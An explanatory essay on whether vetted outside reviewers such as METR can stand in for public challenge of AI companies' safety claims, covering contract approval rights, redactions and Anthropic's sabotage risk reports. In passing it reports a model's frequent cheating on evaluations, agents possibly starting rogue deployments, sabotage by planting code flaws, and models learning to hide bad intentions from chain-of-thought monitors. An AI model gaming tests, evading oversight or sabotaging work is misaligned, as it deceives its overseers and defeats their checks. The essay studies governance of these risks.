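# Can Vetted Reviewers Stand In for Public Challenge to AI Safety Judgments?

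## What vetted review is meant to replace

Vetted review of AI safety is the practice of showing confidential evidence about an AI model to a few chosen outsiders, who then tell everyone else whether it supports the developer's claims. It mostly concerns frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Suppose a company has trained such a model and wants to sell access to it. Its staff have tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it could break into computer networks, and how it behaves when it has a chance to escape its controls. In a public report, the company concludes that the risk is low, but it has blacked out several pages and says it has good reasons for withholding them.

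The company's conclusion is a safety judgment, meaning a decision or claim that a model's risk is low enough to train, use or release it. Anyone can read the conclusion, but nobody outside the company can check it, because the company redacted (removed from the public version) the test questions, the model's answers and the account of the safeguards. One option is to use a cleared reviewer, an outsider who may see non-public evidence about a model on condition of keeping it confidential. A contract, a government security clearance or legislation can set this condition, and legislation does so for the European Union's scientific panel of AI experts. After reading the redacted material, the reviewer can issue an attestation, a public statement that the secret evidence supports the claim.

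The attestation's value depends on what it replaces. Public contestation is the ability of people nobody selected to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge them and get an answer. The redactions make that very difficult, and the attestation is supposed to compensate.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies withhold safety evidence for three reasons, and a redaction alone doesn't show which one applies. Some of the evidence is hazard information, which could help someone cause harm if published. For example, a transcript in which the model corrects a faulty step in growing a dangerous virus is good evidence of what the model can do, but it also gives readers a correction they could use. Other evidence contains trade secrets that competitors would want, such as the method that made the model better at chemistry. Companies withhold the rest for operational security, because it includes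 details such as how they guard the model's files against theft or which signals their monitoring software looks for.

Only the hazard argument is a claim about public safety. A company that makes it is saying that publishing the material would put readers in more danger. The trade-secret argument concerns the company's income and has no bearing on whether the model is safe, even if there is a good case for protecting that income. Operational security is harder to classify. The public has some interest in it because a stolen model could hurt people, but that harm depends on a break-in that may never happen, and the secrecy directly protects the company's own systems. A reader could reasonably accept that a virus protocol is withheld but still object if the length of the tests is withheld only to keep it from a rival.

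Governments face a similar problem in deciding which of their files to release. Under freedom of information laws, a citizen can ask for official documents, and an authority that refuses should normally give a reason, such as privacy, trade secrets or state security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes an exception for cases where giving the reason would reveal the content. The authority may then decline even to confirm that the document exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. Giving a reason for withholding hazard information can carry the same risk. If the company says it cut a passage about a particular family of viruses, an attacker learns where to look.

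However, the hazard label does not justify every redaction made under it. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, the law professor Chinen (2009) found the American government's argument for protecting its intelligence sources and methods compelling in some cases and weak in others, partly because outsiders already know a good deal about certain methods. Similarly, a paragraph of biology that repeats a standard textbook is not much of a hazard, and somebody has to decide which paragraphs those are. If the company decides alone, it can redact an embarrassing result in the name of public safety without readers knowing.

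### Pettit's conditions for contestation

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has given the fullest account of why the ability to challenge a decision matters, in *Republicanism* (1997) and later articles. His account starts from an old idea of freedom. Axtmann (2019) explains in *Freedom and Political Form* that, in Pettit's sense, a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if the other person is kind and never uses that power. The kindness does not help much, because the person still depends on it lasting. Likewise, an AI company may be careful and well-meaning, but the people who have to live with its models still depend on it staying that way.

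Pettit holds that government interference, such as taxation and imprisonment, need not make anyone unfree so long as the people control it, and that voting supplies only half of that control. Elections are fairly good at turning up policies that serve the common interest, but worse at weeding out policies that serve only a faction. Such policies can get through because a majority wants them or because insiders are "able to hide what is going on in the corridors of power" (Pettit 2004, *Depoliticizing Democracy*). To weed them out, individuals and groups must be able to challenge particular decisions with some prospect of success. Pettit compares these challengers to newspaper editors, who do not write the articles but can send them back. Writers take more care when they expect a strict editor, so an editor can have influence without rejecting anything.

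Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, names three preconditions for this editorial power. People need a stock of considerations that all sides accept as relevant to public decisions. They need to be able to see what the government is doing and how it claims to justify it. And they need to be confident that the courts, tribunals or other forums that hear challenges will uphold good ones and reject bad ones. Barros (2023), in *O modelo de democracia contestatória de Philip Pettit*, draws a more practical list from Pettit's work, with separate entries for a channel through which citizens can address officials and a forum that takes up the challenge and answers it satisfactorily. Together, the two lists require accessible reasons, a channel for challenge and a forum that must respond.

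*Depoliticizing Democracy* adds that the people who hear a challenge must not be the people who made the decision. Otherwise the hearing would test very little, and the challenger would have no reason to trust it. Pettit cites evidence from Tom Tyler, who studies why people obey the law, and Tyler's associates. They found that people tend to be content with a ruling to the extent that they see the process as impartial, whether or not they like the result.

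All of this concerns governments. Barros explains that Pettit's usual remedy for private power is the government itself, which citizens can turn to for protection. Applying the conditions to a company therefore takes an extra step, though a fairly small one when the company alone decides whether a product that puts the public at risk is safe enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes that step and calls for impartial review of decisions involving AI. It argues that such review is more than a formality only if it doesn't depend on the provider's permission, reviewers have a right to see the record that nobody can override, and there is a visible route from their decisions to remedies and policy changes.

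The redacted risk report falls short on each of Pettit's conditions. Readers see the conclusion but not the reasons for it. They have a limited channel for objecting, since anyone can write to the company or a newspaper, but a letter is easy to ignore if its writer can't identify a flaw in the evidence. And no forum has to consider the letter unless a law requires it to.

### When secret evidence is acceptable

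This does not mean that the company must publish everything. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defend deliberative democracy, the view that people who make binding decisions owe those bound by them reasons they can understand. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson (2004) test this view on a hard case, the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration defended the invasion partly with secret intelligence, which citizens could not assess at the time. Gutmann and Thompson write that secret evidence can be acceptable if the government can give good reasons for the secrecy and people get an opportunity to challenge the evidence later. They also accept secret operations, provided that a deliberative process justifies the use of such methods at some point. Critics did later challenge the evidence on Iraq and found it inadequate, but the war had already begun.

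Citizens can debate a policy of secrecy without learning the secret it protects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who cannot announce the date of a raid on the local mafia, though everyone can discuss whether the police should carry out surprise raids. Similarly, an AI company can keep the virus protocol secret while publishing its rule for recognising hazard information, the name of whoever applies the rule, and the date when it will reconsider the redactions. Public debate is much harder when the rules of a review are themselves secret, as they are in the United States government's framework for examining new AI models.

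Gutmann and Thompson's other condition, a later chance to challenge the evidence, is easier to meet for some AI secrets than for others. Trade secrets in a fast-moving industry probably lose most of their value within a few years, so a company could release them then with little harm to its business. A working method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. The most dangerous material may therefore never be made public, and selective disclosure through cleared reviewers may be the only kind possible.

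### Four jobs of public challenge

Public challenge serves at least four purposes, and a cleared reviewer is much better suited to some of them than to others.

Public challenge allows critics whom nobody selected to find errors. For example, a microbiologist may know that a laboratory test gives misleading results at the temperature the company used. No one would have put this person on a panel, because no one knew that the temperature mattered. Cleared reviewers can also find errors, perhaps a great many, but mostly of the kinds they know how to look for. A larger and more varied group of reviewers would miss fewer of the errors that public challenge can find, but it would still miss some.

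It also gives someone a motive to attack the claim. A scientist can make a name by refuting a famous result, and a journalist by exposing a false one. Pettit makes the same point about a parliamentary opposition, which has its own reasons to examine the government's actions for signs of sectional interest. A reviewer could in principle have such a motive too, if whoever pays it rewarded it for the faults it finds, or if two reviewers competed. But access to secret files doesn't create the motive, and a reviewer that hopes to be invited back next year has a reason to be lenient.

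Pettit's scheme also lets anyone who believes that a decision serves only special interests start a review. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems, found that when a system tangibly harms identifiable individuals, they usually start the challenge, which often widens from the harm itself to the system's design and the way an institution governs it. A cleared reviewer cannot start a challenge on their behalf, since it usually acts when someone with authority over the files asks it to. At most, an arrangement can let the public petition the reviewer, so that outsiders start the review and the reviewer acts as the forum. The risks from frontier models make this problem worse. A person wrongly refused a loan by a system knows that something has happened, but with a risk of catastrophe there may be no injured person to complain until it is too late,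 and anyone who wants to object beforehand needs the evidence that the company has withheld.

Finally, public challenge obliges the decision-maker to give reasons to those who bear the risk. This matters even when the decision is right. For Gutmann and Thompson, giving reasons respects people as agents who take part in governing their society, rather than as passive subjects. An attestation gives them only a verdict. A reviewer can come closer to giving reasons by publishing a gist, a public summary of secret evidence detailed enough for the person affected to answer it. Writing one for a virus experiment would take skill, but the reviewer could say what kind of test the company ran, how the model's help compared with an internet search, and how much doubt remained.

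### The case for cleared review

Laypeople already rely on experts to judge the safety of bridges, vaccines and much else, and few of them read the studies. Gutmann and Thompson think this is compatible with democracy if two conditions hold. The experts must describe the basis for their conclusions in ways that citizens can understand, and citizens must have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a record of reliable judgments or a structure that gives experts reason to scrutinise one another. Pettit goes much further and would hand whole classes of decisions to bodies independent of politicians, as many countries have done with interest rates and electoral boundaries. He thinks even complaints against the government should be heard "away from the tumult of popular discussion", a phrase that Axtmann quotes with some disapproval.

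Publication can do irreversible damage. Chinen takes as a starting point Thompson's description of the general dilemma, that citizens cannot evaluate some policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy". If the evidence that a model is safe includes instructions for making a weapon, publishing it in full would create the danger that the evidence was supposed to rule out.

Depth of access may matter more than either of these points. Even a complete published report is only a document, while a reviewer inside the company can run new tests on the model, read the raw logs, and ask an engineer why a certain experiment was left out of the report. Half a dozen competent people with a month of such access may well learn more than thousands of people reading the report. Those thousands also don't represent the public very well. Axtmann points to research showing that affluent, well-educated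 people are more likely to take part in politics, and objects that the power to contest is therefore far from equal. Axtmann means this as a criticism of Pettit's theory, but it also makes closed review less of a loss, because open review was never equally open to everyone.

### Why it cannot be a full replacement

A critic of cleared review can accept all of these points and still ask why it is reasonable to rely on an expert. Gutmann and Thompson offer two grounds for trust, a record of reliable judgments and mutual scrutiny among experts, and both depend on other people being able to check. A record supports trust only if outsiders can compare past judgments with the evidence or with what happened afterwards. In this field, what happened afterwards is weak evidence. If a reviewer agrees that the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand and no disaster follows, that was also by far the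 most likely outcome if the true chance was one in twenty. Mutual scrutiny fails in a similar way when a single reviewer holds the file and may not show it to a colleague who disagrees. The public then has to trust the reviewer on much the same basis as it would have had to trust the company.

The comparison with central banks and electoral commissions is also less helpful than it looks. According to Pettit, an electoral commission works under strict guidelines that all sides of politics have accepted, and it will face an outcry if it fails to justify its decisions persuasively. The public can see the new boundaries on a map. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that unelected institutions avoid dominating people only to the extent that those people can still monitor, contest and override them. A reviewer that may publish only one sentence of approval gives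 the public almost nothing to monitor. Barros reports an objection to Pettit from the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who observes that experts have their own values and interests and often settle a question by majority because they disagree. A one-sentence approval can hide this kind of disagreement, since readers cannot tell whether the reviewers were unanimous or split four to three.

Closed review is also more exposed to capture, the drift of a reviewer's judgment toward the interests of those it reviews, through money, access, careers or working relationships. This can happen without a bribe or bad faith. Reviewers may depend on the company for next year's contract, hope to work there, or have spent so many months with its engineers that the engineers' assumptions seem like common sense. Open proceedings do not prevent capture, but they let outsiders notice it. In a closed review,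 the people best placed to notice are the company's own staff, who have little reason to object. Chinen argues that secrecy in intelligence work lets a government make citizens bear the consequences of inaccurate information without having to answer for them, and a company with a confidential safety file is in a similar position.

None of this makes a case for leaving secret evidence unread, since a redacted page that one competent outsider has checked is still better than one that nobody has. On the narrower question of replacement the critic has the better of the argument. A cleared reviewer can take over much of the search for errors, but the other three jobs depend on terms that somebody has to write into a contract or a law, and the terms vary a great deal. Five questions bring out the differences:

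1. **Who chooses the reviewer?** A company that selects and pays its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, or quietly decline to renew a severe one.
2. **What can it see?** Access may extend to the model itself and the raw test records, or stop at a briefing that the company's staff have prepared.
3. **Who decides what it publishes?** Most reviewers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they were shown. Some also work under an approval right, which is a contractual or legal power of the company or the government to stop them from publishing.
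4. **What follows from an adverse finding?** It might block a release or oblige the company to reply in public, or it might end in a private letter.
5. **What can an outsider do with the result?** A detailed gist gives a critic something to dispute, and a right of appeal gives the critic somewhere to take the dispute. A bare attestation leaves only the choice of believing it or not.

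## METR's agreements with AI companies and who controls publication

METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It tries to determine whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have let METR examine their models, often before release, and METR publishes reports on what it finds. No law appoints METR or gives it a right to this access, so it depends on agreements with the companies. Those agreements largely determine what the public learns from its reviews.

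METR can also evaluate models without an agreement. It lists fifteen model evaluations since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. Anyone who tests a released model this way can publish the results without the developer's permission, but sees only what other users see.

METR takes no payment from the companies for this work. Its income comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. An August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reports donor commitments of about $71 million over six months. The companies do give METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which they measure and bill a model's use, and METR uses these for its own research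 and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that fell out with METR would therefore not bankrupt it, but could end its access to that company's unreleased models, which no one else can supply.

### The contract terms OpenAI published

Outsiders rarely see the agreements reviewers sign with AI companies, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the excerpts as illustrative and does not identify which clauses apply to which assessors, so METR's own contract may differ in places.

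Under the excerpt on publications, an assessor may use its results for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the assessor must submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. The last condition lets OpenAI block publication, and the excerpt does not limit its reasons for doing so.

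The definition of confidential information is broad. It includes the outputs of OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" and anything the assessor created or discovered by using them. If a tester gives an unreleased model a chemistry problem and the model solves it, both the solution and the tester's discovery that the model can solve such problems are OpenAI's confidential information.

A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version to the general public by the time the assessor proposes to publish. Many results therefore stop being confidential when the model launches, which helps to explain why testers' reports tend to appear on or after launch day. However, assessors often work with versions that are never released to the public. OpenAI says it gave biology and cybersecurity testers some models without the usual safeguards, to show their underlying capabilities, and let several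 organisations read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. On a plain reading of the definition, results from a version without safeguards stay confidential after the launch. These may be the results that matter most for safety, since a determined attacker will try to get around the safeguards.

Another excerpt softens this a little by ending the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the publicly available version.

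The agreement's terms are also confidential, so an assessor may not be free to explain that the contract is the reason for a gap in its report. OpenAI reduced this problem for its own assessors by choosing to publish the excerpts.

Such a restriction had already hidden a conflict of interest at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. OpenAI paid Epoch to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, and their agreement kept Epoch from revealing OpenAI's involvement until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch presented the benchmark in November without mentioning who had funded it, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know either. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that the group should have negotiated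 harder for the freedom to tell its contributors. Even if the problems were good, people who did not know about the funding could not take the conflict of interest into account, and some contributors might have declined to take part if they had known.

OpenAI says that assessors need non-public information to do their work, and that an NDA lets the company share it. It says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy so that they can add to public understanding without revealing secrets or intellectual property. Asking for confidentiality is reasonable, since no company would hand over an unreleased model without some promise of discretion, and without NDAs there may be no outside testers at all. But confidentiality justifies only a power to remove confidential passages, which is much narrower than a power to approve the whole text.

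Factual accuracy is a looser ground for giving a company the right to approve publication. A company can help by pointing out that a tester has misdescribed a model's settings. But in AI safety, the developer and the tester may agree on every measurement and still disagree about how alarming the results are, and a company with an approval right can present that disagreement as a correction. OpenAI could get accurate reports without that right by sending comments, as a scientific referee does, or by publishing a reply.

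OpenAI also offers all its assessors compensation, as direct payment, free model use or both, because it says the field needs stable funding. It says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors, including METR, decline the money. Payment by the company under review raises separate problems, but assessors that refuse it still have to get their text approved.

The excerpts do not oblige OpenAI to act on an adverse finding or respond to it publicly, though OpenAI has sometimes responded anyway. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it asked outside assessors, including METR, to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become in the hands of malicious users. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This comes fairly close to the forum that must respond in Pettit's scheme, although OpenAI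 chose the critics and could have ignored them.

### METR's notes on independence

METR has disclosed some of these restrictions itself. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, came out on the same day as the contract excerpts and opens with a "note on independence". In the note, METR says that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol has the same note, and the August 2025 report on GPT-5 also has one.

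For GPT-5, readers also know roughly what METR took out. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in a comment on the forum LessWrong: details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR sent to OpenAI six days before publication. Sato added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

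The checklist is probably the most important of these. METR's assessment of GPT-5 rested partly on things OpenAI told it that it could not see for itself. METR summarized such assurances in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the summary shows how much an assessment can depend on them. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It also made an assumption about how quickly capabilities could grow over the following six months, but the summary discloses only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about this.

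An outside critic can challenge much of the rest of that report. METR gives its measurements with wide margins of error, recalculates them under other scoring rules and lists ways it could be wrong, so someone who thinks its tasks are too easy or too unlike real work can argue from what it has published. But the critic cannot check the assurances, for which METR relies on the company much as the public would have to.

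The note on GPT-5.6 Sol has the fullest footnote. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidentiality and intellectual property issues but would not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone in response to the review. It could publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR wrote, the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

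METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did depend on information from OpenAI. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's frequent cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were unpublished at the time, OpenAI could have stopped METR from using them.

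METR's statement that no conclusion changed is valuable, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but it covers only what happened after METR had a draft. Pettit's point about the influence of a strict editor applies here with the roles reversed, because these contracts make the company the editor. METR's staff knew from the start that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff would read every sentence. They may have written exactly what they would have written otherwise, but the fact that no conclusion changed during review cannot show that. A note on independence can also appear only on a report that OpenAI has approved.

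Confidentiality also limits what METR's staff say outside their reports. The rules METR described in February 2026 sort information into six levels of sensitivity and cover its relationships with AI companies as well as the models themselves. Staff should not base comments about a company on non-public information. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. One mistake to avoid is confirming that METR does not have access to something, since listeners could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

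These are sensible precautions for an organisation that holds confidential information, but they make METR's silence hard to interpret. Suppose a company publishes a misleading account of a model that METR has examined. A METR researcher who knows the account is misleading can object only with evidence that is already public. Readers may take the lack of protest to mean that the experts agree with the company.

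### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried a different kind of agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how it used and supervised such models and how fast they were improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

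METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four. Under the pilot agreements, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. These terms were an improvement on those in OpenAI's contract excerpts, because a company could withhold facts about itself but could not veto METR's judgment of the industry.

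METR openly states that companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. It adds that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag these removals. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was missing, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that little was missing.

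METR also says that its need for strong working relationships with the companies influenced the project's design, including the companies' right to withdraw, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions METR resisted. METR set a relatively high bar for pushing back. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

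METR mentions that last practice while explaining how relationships affected its work. Cutting weak and irrelevant claims seems like ordinary good editing, but if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that made a company look good, the report leans slightly towards the companies even though every sentence in it is true. That would be a mild form of capture. METR deserves credit for describing the pressure, and it stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot measure the effect without the claims it dropped.

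Critics think the ties go deeper. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also houses some AI company staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, because it lacks independence and staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about authority seems the strongest, because METR might be able to move offices and hire more people, but it cannot give itself a right to continued access to Anthropic.

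### What silent exit does to the evidence

A company in the pilot could also withdraw for any reason until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. If it did, METR would not tell the public that it had taken part. Undisclosed withdrawals can mislead readers even if METR is completely honest about the companies that stay.

As a hypothetical example, suppose four companies enter a review and the reviewer's tests are never wrong. Each company has a 90% chance of a good result if the industry is healthy, and a 50% chance if it is troubled. A reader who initially thinks both conditions are equally likely then sees a published report with no bad results, but doesn't know how many companies entered.

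If nobody can leave, a clean report requires all four results to be good. That happens 66% of the time in the healthy industry (0.9⁴) and 6% of the time in the troubled one. A clean report is therefore strong evidence that the industry is healthy, and should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 91%. If every company with a bad result leaves, the report will be clean as long as at least one company remains, which is very likely in either industry. A clean report should then raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 52%.

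| Chance that a company with a bad result leaves (invented) | Clean report in a healthy industry | Clean report in a troubled industry | Reader's confidence that the industry is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 6% | 91% |
| 50% | 81% | 31% | 72% |
| 100% | nearly 100% | 94% | 52% |

The middle row is perhaps the most instructive. Even if a company with a bad result is as likely to stay as to leave, a clean report is much weaker evidence. Readers also can't tell which row applies, because they don't see companies leave.

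This discount applies to conclusions about the industry. Another company's withdrawal does not weaken a sound finding about one named company. That finding becomes weaker only if the named company can itself withdraw and try again later, since with enough attempts a poor performer may get a good result by luck. This could matter because METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

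METR concluded in its report that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them very hard to stop. The four companies stayed in a project that ended with this finding, which suggests that they were not taking part only for praise. But METR assessed the companies as a group and did not compare them, so no company was singled out. If it had ranked them, the lowest-ranked company might have withdrawn.

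The right to leave probably also affected METR's dealings with the companies that stayed. Until a company approved its disclosures, METR could lose everything it had learned about that company in a dispute over a redaction. METR could be aware of this risk without any threat from the company, and it is one plausible reason METR set a high bar for objecting.

METR could repair much of the damage by publishing the number of companies that entered. In the invented example, a reader who knows that four companies entered and four finished can return to 91% confidence, because nobody left. METR could report the number without naming the companies, although people might guess who they were in an industry this small. It would be better still for a reviewer to announce the participants at the start. The likely objection is that some companies would then refuse to join, and for a first attempt METR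 may have been right to accept weaker evidence in return for getting four companies to take part. The case for letting companies leave silently gets weaker each time the exercise is repeated, as companies and readers come to treat the result as a regular check.

### The terms after the pilot

AI companies continued to have approval rights after the pilot. A month later, OpenAI had one over the GPT-5.6 Sol report. Anthropic had one in October 2026, when METR reviewed a section of the company's latest risk report, which sets out the dangers of its models. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

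Some of those terms were already in use. METR lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026, when its staff were working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people that spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic announced in mid-October that it was giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. This let METR's staff look around and ask follow-up questions, whereas in the pilot they had worked with the models and information that each company handed over.

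Anthropic's stated reasons resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also promised that METR would publish its results. After that announcement, Anthropic could hardly have withdrawn without anyone noticing, whatever the contract allowed. But METR's staff had already been working for about nine weeks, so most of the project took place without that protection.

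On 5 November, METR published its findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), sets out the new rules on publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. In the pilot, METR had decided which redactions were worth mentioning, and it did not mention many of them. This time it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

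Under these terms METR could still disagree with the company it was reviewing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions with the public, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is mainly a trade-secret reason. Someone who fears a race between companies could also call it a safety reason, since faster rivals might take more risks, but that argument would let a company withhold almost any useful technical fact. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had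 several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would help with such evidence, but outsiders cannot give one because they cannot see it.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued for a much higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra's aim is for outside scientists to have to trust evaluators only not to lie. They should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions, without relying on the evaluators' judgment. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but argues that if evaluators normally publish their evidence and methods, others can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, though not by METR's choice. Readers knew where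 the gaps were, but they mostly had to take METR's word on the most informative evidence.

OpenAI changed its terms in the same month, when it signed agreements letting METR and three other assessors work with some of its internal resources. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the conditions announced by another of the four, the evaluation group Apollo Research. Under these conditions, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The contract excerpts from a year earlier contained no such limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Someone still has to decide whether a redaction is really about confidentiality, and an unfavourable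 finding will often rest on confidential evidence.

Apollo also agreed to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but an engineer's remark that a test was skipped may be hard to prove from files. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but objects that the access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. In September, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

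## METR's check of what Anthropic removed from its risk reports

METR has also taken on a narrower job for Anthropic. It reads unredacted safety reports and tells the public whether the redacted passages matter. The reports argue that Anthropic's models carry little risk of sabotage. By "sabotage", Anthropic means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting a hidden flaw in code to help a future model, or deliberately doing poor safety research.

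Anthropic writes the risk report and marks the passages it wants to withhold. A small team at METR gets the full text and can question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR reviews the argument and the redactions, and Anthropic can revise the report to address METR's objections. Before METR publishes its review, Anthropic checks it for confidential information. The public gets the redacted report and METR's attestation about the redactions.

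### The pilot of October 2025

The first trial covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the announcement, describes it as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material is missing, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gives in public.
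- Balance: whether the cuts are a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the missing text bears on any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The cuts were fairly small. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they covered technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both reasons, found the balance reasonable, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. Without that confirmation, readers could not know that the unmarked pages were complete.

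Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. These covered how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models (a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power), and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared such an estimate with METR, but it kept the figures secret. METR thought this appropriate. However, it could not directly verify the figures, so it had to rely on Anthropic, as readers did, for the redacted information that mattered most to its assessment.

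To reduce this reliance, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, as it had asked OpenAI, and then got permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. It completed one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR included the checklist in its review but could not publish the answers.

One of those answers turned out to be wrong, or at least too confident. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought. The question mattered because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down, and Anthropic's monitoring depended partly on reading that reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts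 of its report. This exchange is probably the best evidence in the series that a cleared reviewer can find errors that public criticism would miss, since the first answer was confidential and nobody outside could have asked the follow-up question.

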